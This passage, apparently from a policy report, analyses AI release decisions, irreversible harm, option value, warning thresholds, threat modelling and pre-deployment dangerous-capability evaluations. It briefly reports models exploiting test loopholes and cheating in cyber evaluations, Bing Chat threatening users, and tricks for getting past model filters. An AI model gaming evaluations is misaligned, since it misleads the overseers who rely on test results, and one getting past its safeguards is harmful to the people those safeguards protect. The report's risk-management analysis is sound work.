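Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further use, but it cannot take back instructions or software that the model has already produced. The withdrawal itself is easy to reverse. The US government, for example, banned access to Mythos and restored it in the same month. A developer can likewise keep its weights private and publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published.

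Withdrawing a released model is useful even if some copies remain. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Deletion does less to stop determined attackers, who can use a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere.

The same problem makes a capability permanent even if nobody knew about it at release. Suppose a developer tests a model in March, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights in April. In October, a researcher finds a combination of prompts and software tools that enables the model to attack industrial equipment. If the model ran only on the developer's servers, the developer could start blocking such requests at once. With published weights, the danger increases after the discovery, because everyone who kept a copy already has the capability and can use it once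 they learn the method.

A model could easily turn out to be more capable after release than its developers expected. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues observe that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after deployment, and that a model may do better in a slightly different setting or after further improvements. Bengio and colleagues describe reported cases in which outsiders built extra software around a model and got stronger hacking performance than its pre-release tests had measured.

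A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build in safeguards before release that can survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added later. Removing this material may also make the model worse at legitimate work. The Centre for Future Generations describes a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training when they adapted it for their own purposes.

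### The benefits of openness and the argument from marginal risk

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so most universities and small companies could never build one. With open weights, they can adapt an existing model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own computers without sending private data to anyone else. Outside researchers can also examine the model and find flaws its developer missed. The Centre for Future Generations concedes that few studies measure the economic benefits of open weights directly, and infers them partly from the value of open-source software.

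Some of these benefits depend on the release being irreversible. No company or government can switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own machines. Publishing a model also spreads power more widely, which could make misuse more likely but also make it harder for a few companies or governments to control AI permanently.

Supporters of open release also argue that critics should look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, another one gives them little. Zhang describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed model, and about as well as leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Withholding it would apparently have kept little from an attacker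 who could use those models instead. But according to Zhang, OpenAI's study concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, is a sensible way to judge a single release, but the result depends on what counts as available. A closed model with good filters may contain as much knowledge as an open one and still give an attacker much less help. Small increases also add up, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If each of twenty releases raises the chance of an attack by 5% over the level before it, the chance ends up about 2.7 times as high, although no single release looked alarming. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Developers could reduce the total risk by withdrawing some hosted models, but with open weights they can only stop releasing more.

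### Two hard cases

A cyberattack can cause both reversible and irreversible harm. Suppose criminals use AI to break into a hospital's computers, encrypt its files and publish its patients' records. The hospital restores its systems from backups within two weeks, and patients change their passwords. But nobody can make a diagnosis secret again once thousands of people have copied it. The loss of privacy became irreversible when the criminals copied the records, perhaps weeks before the hospital noticed the attack. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each harm is reversible than to classify the whole attack.

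The loss of privacy is sudden and irreversible, but it only partly fits the argument for early warning. Other hospitals can still learn from the attack and protect their own records, although the first patients have already been harmed. Learning from accidents would fail if the same flaw exposed a whole country's records at once.

The loss of human skills could become irreversible without ever being sudden. If doctors increasingly rely on AI to read scans, they may practise less, medical schools may stop teaching the skill, and the last people who could teach it may eventually retire. A country could still rebuild the skill from books and old scans, but that might take decades, which would be too slow for patients who need a doctor during a long AI failure. However, nobody has shown that a whole profession would lose a skill this way.

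In this example, the point of no return is roughly when the last teachers retire, but the harm may begin only years later, when the AI fails. Regular tests of how well doctors read scans without AI could reveal the decline while there are still people able to teach them.

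## When is it right to act before the evidence is conclusive?

A developer may suspect that its new model could help someone cause irreversible harm, but lack the evidence to show it. More testing would improve the evidence but delay the model's benefits. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first in disputes about the environment.

### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to build in a wild valley. A government that builds cannot get the valley back, but one that leaves it alone can still build next year. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it has an extra reason to wait, because waiting lets it act on what it learns. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open option value. A government that compares only the average costs and benefits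 of building now ignores option value and will build too readily, even if it is not averse to risk. But option value is zero if no new information will arrive, or if nothing the government could learn would change its decision.

Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information can be a reason for either more or less caution today when the decision is how much to do, and not simply whether to do it. The direction depends on how today's choice affects later ones. Suppose a government wants to protect its people against one of two pathogens but won't know which until next year. It can spend 10 now on vaccines against both, or 6 next year on a vaccine against the right one. If it is confident that no attack will come before then, it should postpone the precaution. Waiting has option value here because the government cannot recover money spent on the wrong vaccine.

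Sunstein bases a precautionary principle for irreversible harm on option value. He argues that when regulators face an irreversible loss and do not know how likely it is or when it would come, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, much as people pay for insurance. He rejects stronger principles that forbid an activity until someone proves it safe, because precautions carry risks of their own and such a rule would forbid many of them too. Under his principle, regulators should pay no more for an option than it is worth.

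### A worked release decision

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes an irreversible loss of 200. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be anything that measures both benefits and harms, such as billions of dollars.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 20 − 0.1 × 200 = **0** |
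| Wait one period for perfect information | 0.9 × 10 = **9** |
| Release now, if the harm can be stopped after a loss of 5 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 5) = **18.5** |
| Wait one period for an imperfect test | 0.81 × 10 + 0.03 × (10 − 200) = **2.4** |

If the developer releases the model now, the benefit of 20 cancels the expected loss of 20, so releasing is worth 0. If it waits one period and learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, it gives up the first period's benefit but releases the model only if it is safe, and this option is worth 9. The delay is useful only because of what the developer learns. If it waited and learned nothing, releasing the model in the second period would be worth −10.

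The answer changes if the developer can withdraw a dangerous model after the first period and lose only 5. Releasing now is then worth 18.5, about twice as much as waiting. The model is as useful and as likely to be dangerous as before, so the difference comes entirely from being able to stop the harm.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. The test in the last row catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Waiting for it is worth 2.4, which is the benefit from safe models that pass (8.1) minus the expected loss from dangerous models that pass (5.7). A test that wrongly fails 10% of safe models would have to catch about 57% of dangerous ones to break even. If it caught fewer, the developer would do better not to wait for it.

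The result also depends heavily on the chance that the model is dangerous. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, releasing now would be worth 18, while waiting for perfect information would be worth only 9.9. With the imperfect test, waiting is best only if the chance is between about 8% and 14%. Below that range the developer should release at once, and above it should not release even a model that passes. Three people who put the chance at 5%, 10% and 15% would therefore want three different policies, even if they agreed about everything else.

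The example shows that irreversibility can change the right decision, and that an imperfect test can be worth waiting for. Nobody knows the real probabilities this precisely, so the example can't settle whether a company should hold back a real model. It also leaves out competitors. If a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the developer would give up the benefit of its own model without preventing the harm. Adding up gains and losses also ignores the fact that the people who benefit may not be the ones who suffer.

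### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the worked example, the developer learns by waiting, but people may have to use a technology to find out what is wrong with it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back and continue to suffer damage. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If *μ* is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, then *μ* falls over time as follows:

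d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Society does best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it would do least damage, and in the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

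People should adopt a better technology more slowly when the damage from a disaster would be larger than the technology's benefits. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and when its benefits are growing quickly, a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. For smaller harms, faster growth favours faster adoption. The decades-long delays in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are not a useful guide for AI, because they assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from adopting it early.

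They also assume that people learn equally fast however many sectors adopt the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology and are more likely to discover it the more widely it is used. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 26% chance of also causing damage of 4 in each period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, nobody should adopt the technology, because the expected damage of 1.04 per period slightly exceeds the benefit.

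If people learn by doing and can reverse their choice, they should adopt fully at once. They accept an expected loss of 0.04 in the first period and gain 0.67 in the second, because they continue only if no harm has appeared. If they cannot reverse it, Gans's equations favour adoption at about half scale, which gives people a chance to find a problem while limiting the damage they would be stuck with. In general, he finds that the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption as follows, where an optimist is someone who would adopt on current evidence:

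| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by doing** | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| **Lab learning** | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. A laboratory test can show whether a model gives correct advice on growing a virus, but not how students will behave once they all have a chatbot. Gans thinks laboratory learning is weakest where AI changes human behaviour. He is mainly concerned with familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can usually detect and correct after the first cases. But a biological attack could be the first evidence from use that a model is dangerous.

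Both papers also treat damage as proportional to adoption. That makes sense for job losses, but one attacker with one copy of a model could do enormous damage, so releasing the model to half as many people might not halve the risk. The case for learning by doing is therefore much weaker for sudden and irreversible harm than for AI in general. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that trying a technology in a few sectors could help people learn, but they leave this out of their equations.

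### The costs of acting early

If a model would speed up the search for a new drug, delaying its release means that some patients will die who would otherwise have lived, and their deaths are as irreversible as deaths in an attack. In the worked example, the delay is unnecessary nine times out of ten. If the benefit were above about 18 per period instead of 10, the developer should release the model now, despite the 10% chance of disaster. Even the prospect of new rules can discourage useful work. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

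These drawbacks are a good reason to keep restrictions narrow. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving companies alone by temporarily barring a new technology only from the sectors where it could do the most damage. Similarly, a developer could release a model for most purposes but withhold help with dangerous laboratory work, if it hosts the model itself and its filters work.

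Technologies, like rules, can be hard to reverse. In 1980 David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, society can easily change its course but does not know enough about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, too much depends on the technology for change to be easy. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where countries chose early designs for military reasons and then found it hard to switch to ones that might have been safer or more efficient. He recommends public funding for different kinds of AI, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant kind proves harmful.

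Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to act early, but an early rule may be wrong and, like a technology, become entrenched. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, observes that every change to a law means a new political battle, and that it is hard to take powers back from an agency. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He suggests measures that leave more room for revision, such as a law that requires outside audits but leaves the details to companies, or a new institute that at first can publish advice but not enforce it. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan from the start for changing their thresholds, and for replacing the quantity they measure if it stops being useful. Such flexible rules do less damage if they are mistaken, but they may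 also offer less protection against a real danger.

Another worry is that anyone who can invent the size of a speculative loss can justify any precaution. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 million has the same expected loss as the 10% chance of losing 200 in the worked example. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate.

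People can sometimes judge a danger by understanding how it would come about, even though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no record of such disasters to count. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Theory can also rule out a danger. Shah and colleagues recall that Manhattan Project scientists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until they ruled it out by theoretical analysis. Policymakers can therefore ask anyone who proposes a precaution to explain how the harm would happen and what finding would show that the fear was mistaken.

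False alarms also do harm, partly because people may stop trusting the warnings. Of 100 models like the one in the worked example, 90 would be safe and 10 dangerous. The test would fail 9 of the safe models and 7 of the dangerous ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, about 93% of the same test's alarms would be false, and developers might start to ignore them. In the worked example, if the developer ignored more than about one alarm in five and released the model anyway, it would have done better not to wait for the test.

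A developer could reduce false alarms by stopping a release only if the model also fails a second test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, the developer would wrongly stop 1% of safe models but catch only 49% of dangerous ones. This procedure would be worth −0.8, which is worse than releasing at once. It may be better to respond to a first alarm with a less disruptive step, such as more testing or a release to fewer users, and save a long halt for stronger evidence. A false alarm would then do less harm, so people would have less reason to ignore the next one.

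### How much evidence to demand

People who agree that policy should rest on evidence still disagree about how much evidence governments need before they act. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues reply that if the standard is too high, policymakers will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the risks.

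Evidence of AI risks is limited partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good safety record can be misleading. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence that a rare failure won't happen, since even with a 5% chance of disaster on each launch, there would be a 63% chance of nine successes in a row.

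Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the campaigns by which tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation. An industry can exploit honest scientific doubt, as those companies did, but people who ask for more evidence about AI may still be sincere. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating them all alike.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules for AI, including registration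 of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Without a law that requires developers to document their risks, companies have a reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email reporting a design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer must document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping no records.

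In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as publishing safety information, testing by outsiders and reporting harmful events. They therefore agree with Casper and colleagues on much of what governments should do first. The two groups differ more on how strong the evidence should be before governments go further.

Process rules have drawbacks as well. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible". That is plausible for a form that a company fills in, but less plausible for an outside assessment that delays a release. Process rules may also be too slow for a sudden risk. An annual report would give little warning of a capability that appears and spreads within a few months.

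Shah and colleagues consider which risks Google DeepMind's safety research should address now. For most risks, they favour releasing a technology in stages and correcting problems as they appear, because premature rules can backfire. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought significant economic benefits without making flying less safe. They reject this approach for risks that could significantly harm humanity, but they do not try to prepare for every conceivable one. They work now on those that foreseeable improvements in AI could make real, and defer those that depend on more distant capabilities until there is more evidence about how such capabilities would arise. By then it should be easier to design safeguards, or it may be clear that none are necessary.

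Putting off research on a risk can have option value, but the information gained by waiting may come too late. Shah and colleagues defer work on risks from AI systems that edit their own weights, from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and from goal drift, in which a model learns new concepts while people are using it and its goals change as a result. They rely on their assumption that capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, and on safety research speeding up along with the rest of AI.

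One of their reasons for deferring goal drift has since weakened. In April 2025 they argued that AI was still much worse than people at learning new skills on the spot, and cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Scores on its first version have risen substantially.

High scores on such a test do not show that a model's goals will drift. Shah and colleagues also deferred the risk because current designs limit how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do. But they said researchers should keep monitoring this kind of learning to notice when goal drift becomes more plausible, so by their own rule the higher scores are a reason to reconsider the risk.

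## What can be watched before harm occurs?

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond before the point of no return, so anyone choosing which signals to watch has to consider how much time each would give as well as how reliable it is.

### How much lead time a warning needs

People need time to detect a signal, decide what to do and do it. When a developer uses an alert threshold, the time available depends on how far it lies below the danger threshold and how quickly models improve. If the measured capability doubles in time *T* and the thresholds are *n* doublings apart, the warning comes in time when

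*nT* > *g* + *d* + *r*

Here *g* is the interval between tests, *d* is the time to reach a decision, and *r* is the time to put the response in place. The whole interval counts because the developer's models may cross the alert threshold the day after a test.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours, and sets the alert threshold two doublings lower, at 10 hours. The developer tests every three months and needs one month to decide and three more to build safeguards. The doubling times below are close to those that METR and AISI have measured.

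| Doubling time | Time between the thresholds | Left after a three-month gap between tests | Left after four months to decide and respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 89 days | About 6 months | About 3 months | About 1 month too late |

With a doubling time of seven months, the developer finishes its safeguards seven months before its models become dangerous. With a doubling time of 89 days and the same thresholds, tests and plan, the models become dangerous about a month before the safeguards are ready. At that faster pace, a six-month gap between tests would be enough to use up the margin.

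A lower alert threshold would restore the margin. At a doubling time of 89 days, seven months is about 2.4 doublings, so the threshold would have to be about 7.6 hours. At a doubling time of seven months, 20 hours would be enough. But a lower threshold would also make more models trigger the alert while they are still far from dangerous. Developers can also respond faster. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that they do most of the preparation before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

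The calculation assumes smooth progress, but developers produce models one at a time, and a single model can pass both thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. That lead alone would have used up all the spare time in the first row.

### Tracing the path from a model to harm

To know which capability to measure, a developer first has to work out how its model could lead to harm. This is called threat modelling. Nuclear and aviation engineers do something similar with event trees, which follow a failure forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its possible causes. For AI misuse, the method has roughly five steps:

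1. Choose a harm and the kind of people who might cause it.
2. Break their path to the harm into separate steps.
3. Estimate how likely they are to succeed at each step without AI.
4. Find the bottleneck, the step where AI could help them most.
5. Choose tasks that show whether a model can remove the bottleneck, and test the model on them.

Suppose a criminal group has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in a company's software, a 50% chance of writing a program that exploits it, a 50% chance of getting in unnoticed and an 80% chance of then installing its malware. Multiplying these invented figures gives the attack a 1% chance of success. If an AI model made the last step certain to succeed, that chance would rise only to 1.25%, but it would rise to 20% if the model made finding a flaw certain instead. An AI developer should therefore watch how well its models find flaws.

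Campos and colleagues suggest getting such estimates from a Delphi survey, a structured way of combining expert judgements. The experts might identify a hacking task that, if a model mastered it, would raise criminals' chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A benchmark built from such tasks would be more informative than an ordinary one because its scores would correspond to changes in real-world risk.

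A threat model covers only the paths to harm that someone has thought of. For example, developers might test whether a model learned dangerous biology during training but overlook that a user could give it a stack of papers on the subject. Campos and colleagues point out that this second path opened up when models became able to read long documents. They recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list, and a new threat model whenever testers find a new danger. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

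### Early signs and causal maps

Threat modelling works best for harms that the next few models might make possible. To look further ahead, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes watching for early signs, which it calls "canaries" after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

Researchers first ask experts what AI would have to achieve before a particular event could happen. The questions should draw on what the experts know from their own work. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the path to human-level AI, but can explain what today's methods fail to do, and overcoming each of these limitations becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map on which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that every route to a later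 milestone must pass through.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples is the use of AI to manipulate voters. They would first ask people who run online political campaigns what limits their influence. One plausible answer is that voters stop talking to automated accounts when they realise that no human is there. Language experts would then map the abilities that a more convincing automated account needs. They might identify sentiment analysis, the detection of emotion and opinion in text, as the ability to watch.

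This bottleneck has since weakened. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing. This supports watching language ability as a canary, because it suggests that influencing an election has become easier. It does not show that AI has changed an election or that anyone will use it to do so.

The second illustration concerns AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about the limits of machine learning, but she and Whittlestone drew the map themselves. One of their three canaries was the ability to represent things as separate, abstract parts that can be recombined, as *x* in algebra can stand for any number. They expected other abilities, including grammar and mathematical reasoning, to depend on it.

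Models now write fluent prose and solve very hard mathematics problems, so they largely have these later abilities. It is much harder to say whether the canary came first, because such an abstract ability is useful as a warning only if researchers agree beforehand on a test for it. The voter example is more practical because it concerns a specific harm and people who have faced the obstacles themselves.

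Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a map may be wrong and that drawing one could speed up AI research by showing which problems matter most. They would still rather watch too many milestones than miss an important one. They also concede that the method assumes a delay between milestones. If one breakthrough makes the others possible within weeks, there may be too little time to respond, even with a correct map.

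### Forecasts and their record

Many AI forecasts come from surveys of experts on when AI will reach some milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone criticise these surveys because the questions are often ambiguous and the respondents have no training in forecasting. The experts' answers also differ widely, and a survey cannot show who is right, why they disagree or what would change their minds.

Statistical forecasts have a mixed record. Owen found that they work better for average scores than for individual tasks. This is a problem for early warning, which usually concerns individual abilities.

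Forecasts of the pace of progress have also gone out of date quickly. Within three months, AISI cut its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7. For a government with an alert threshold two doublings below the danger threshold, that revision would have reduced the expected warning time from 16 months to just over 9.

Policymakers have been surprised too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models.

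The misses on pace and policy were underestimates. A few well-known surprises are too little evidence that forecasters always underestimate progress, but they do show that a margin based on a single doubling time is unreliable. Forecasts can still help a developer prepare. Campos and colleagues suggest using the statistical relationship between computing power and performance to predict which thresholds the next model will cross, so that safeguards are ready in time. The developer would then test the model to check the prediction.

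### Risk indicators, control indicators and coloured lines

Campos and colleagues pair two kinds of measurement because risk depends on safeguards as well as capabilities. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as the number of times users get past the safeguards each month, shows how well those safeguards work.

One fictional example uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60% on it, the developer must have reached level 3 on a scale of security against theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the tolerated risk, the capability score and the required safeguards determine the third. A company that wants less risk must either stop at a lower score or protect the model better. If it cannot reach the required level of protection, it should pause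 development.

Campos and colleagues admit that these links are still hard to quantify reliably. But the pairing is useful because it shows that a model can become riskier without becoming more capable, for example when someone publishes a new way past its filters. They also recommend tracking indicators outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. Developers should repeat their tests after a set increase in training compute and at fixed intervals, since better prompts and tools can improve a finished model.

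Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare thresholds based on training compute, estimated risk and model capabilities. Training compute is easy to measure and to predict early, but it is a poor guide to risk, so they would use it only to decide which models need a closer look. Estimated risk would be the ideal basis in theory, but the estimates are too unreliable. Capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute and can be estimated more reliably than risk itself. They advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

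Chinese organisations have developed a similar system of red and yellow lines. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes a yellow line that a model would cross before reaching a red line of extreme risk. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, used both lines in a risk management framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), developers whose models approach a yellow line should add protection and oversight before going further. A model that crosses a red line may face limits on its release or further development. One red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework prescribes two biology benchmarks for testing models against it.

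A yellow line is an alert threshold, so it works only if it is far enough from the red line. Describing a model as "approaching" danger does not establish how many months remain. *Towards AI-45° Law* would require only basic testing of models below the yellow line, but basic testing may be too weak to show that a model has crossed the line.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt the lines to open-weight models. They consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. They conclude that the developer's tests before release should trigger action at a lower capability level than for a hosted model, because the developer loses most of its controls once it publishes the model.

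The table compares the signals available before people use a model. The lead times are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Signal | What it measures | Who can see it | Likely lead time | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources used to train a model | The developer, and regulators if it tells them | Months, since developers plan it before training | Misses gains from better methods and from computing power used after training |
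| Risk indicators | What a model can do in tests | The developer and invited testers | Months, if the alert threshold is low enough | Weak elicitation hides ability |
| Control indicators | How well safeguards resist attack | The developer and its auditors | Days to months, if testers find a weakness before attackers do | Attackers may use methods that nobody tested |
| Milestones on a causal map | Progress on abilities that make others possible | Anyone who follows published research | Months to years | The map may be wrong, and companies may keep advances secret |
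| Expert forecasts | What informed people expect | Anyone | Years | Experts disagree, and trends change |

### Signals from use

Once people are using a model, its developer and others can learn from what they do with it.

| Signal | What it measures | Who can see it | Likely lead time | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse reports | Suspicious requests and attempted attacks | The developer of a hosted model | Days to months before a larger attack | Skilled attackers may avoid notice |
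| Near misses | Failures that stopped short of serious harm | Those involved, and anyone they tell | Possibly months, if a larger failure has the same cause | People may hide mistakes or take luck for safety |
| Incident databases | Harm that someone has reported | The public | None for the first harm of its kind | Counts also rise with use and publicity |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know or suspect | Employees, then whoever they tell | Possibly months, since staff see models before release | One person may know only part of the story, and others may be afraid to speak |

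The developer of a hosted model can look for patterns across many users. One question about a company's network may be innocent, but a hundred accounts asking related questions in a week may belong to people preparing an attack. Developers can no longer see these patterns once they publish a model's weights, and Tse and colleagues add that developers also cannot trace misuse back to its source. A lack of misuse reports about an open-weight model is therefore very weak evidence that nobody is misusing it.

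Whistleblowers are important because bad news often doesn't reach the people in charge. Campos and colleagues explain that managers at every level have reasons to pass on good news, so senior executives may hear only a small part of what they need to know. Employees may also discover by chance a danger that no planned test would have found. Aviation companies try to create a "just culture", in which staff can report problems without retaliation. Campos and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting for AI developers.

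Reports of incidents and near misses are most useful when they reach people who can prevent a repeat. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and other developers. Developers would receive each other's reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join. Commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments.

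Few countries have such a system working reliably. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% of them, at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report's definition of an AI incident covers only events that cause consequences such as injury, disruption or loss of property, so a country that adopted it would need a separate category for near misses.

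Databases of past harm can show which ordinary harms are spreading, but they too give little warning of an event without precedent. Kolt and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database, which in 2024 held more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems in use. Neither it nor similar databases tracked near misses, vulnerabilities or risks that people expected but had not yet seen, and they contained comparatively little about catastrophic risks.

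If each incident had a 0.15% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,000 incidents. A record of 2,000 incidents without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with about three catastrophes in the next 2,000. This calculation assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. If the next model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, the record contains no information about that danger.

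### When a measure becomes a target

Most of these signals become less reliable once people are rewarded for better results on them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a company looks safer when it reports fewer incidents, it can either prevent more incidents or record fewer of them.

Safeguards can appear to improve in the same way. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 known tricks for getting past a model's filters, and 200 of them work. The developer then trains the model to resist those tricks until only 10 work, so the measured failure rate falls from 20% to 1%. If new tricks still work 15% of the time, the protection against an inventive attacker has hardly improved.

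Risk estimates are especially easy to skew. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company has an incentive to produce low estimates if it must stop when its estimated risk passes a limit. In the four-step attack described above, a company could cut its estimate of the total risk by 59%, from 1% to about 0.4%, by lowering its estimate for each step by a fifth, and each change might look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

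Capability scores can also be unreliable even when the developer is honest. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. Developers can reduce the problem by changing the tests often, keeping some secret and comparing several indicators. But secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, so Campos and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the test methods and run their own evaluations.

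## What can pre-deployment checks detect, and what do they miss?

Most of what anyone can learn about a model's dangers before its release comes from tests. The main kind is the dangerous capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testers also attack the model's safeguards and run trials with volunteers, and developers can combine the results into an argument that the model is safe enough to release.

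### One evaluation from start to finish

In the four-step attack described earlier, the criminals' bottleneck was finding a usable flaw in a company's software. Suppose a developer tests a model for this ability. Before testing, it sets the danger threshold at finding and exploiting flaws in half of the programs that criminals would plausibly attack.

The developer then collects 50 such programs as tasks. The flaws must be unpublished, or the model might reproduce the answers from its training data. Security experts attempt the same tasks to find out whether the tasks are realistic and how long they take a person.

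The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance so that the developer doesn't underestimate what it can do. The developer gives the model the software tools a criminal would have, tries different instructions, and allows plenty of time and several attempts. It also uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, since criminals may find a way around refusals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a common feature of developers' policies.

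A program can score each attempt by checking whether the model gained access to a protected file. But someone should also read the records of what the model did, because it may have exploited a fault in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is, or less capable if it wastes time on a cheat that fails.

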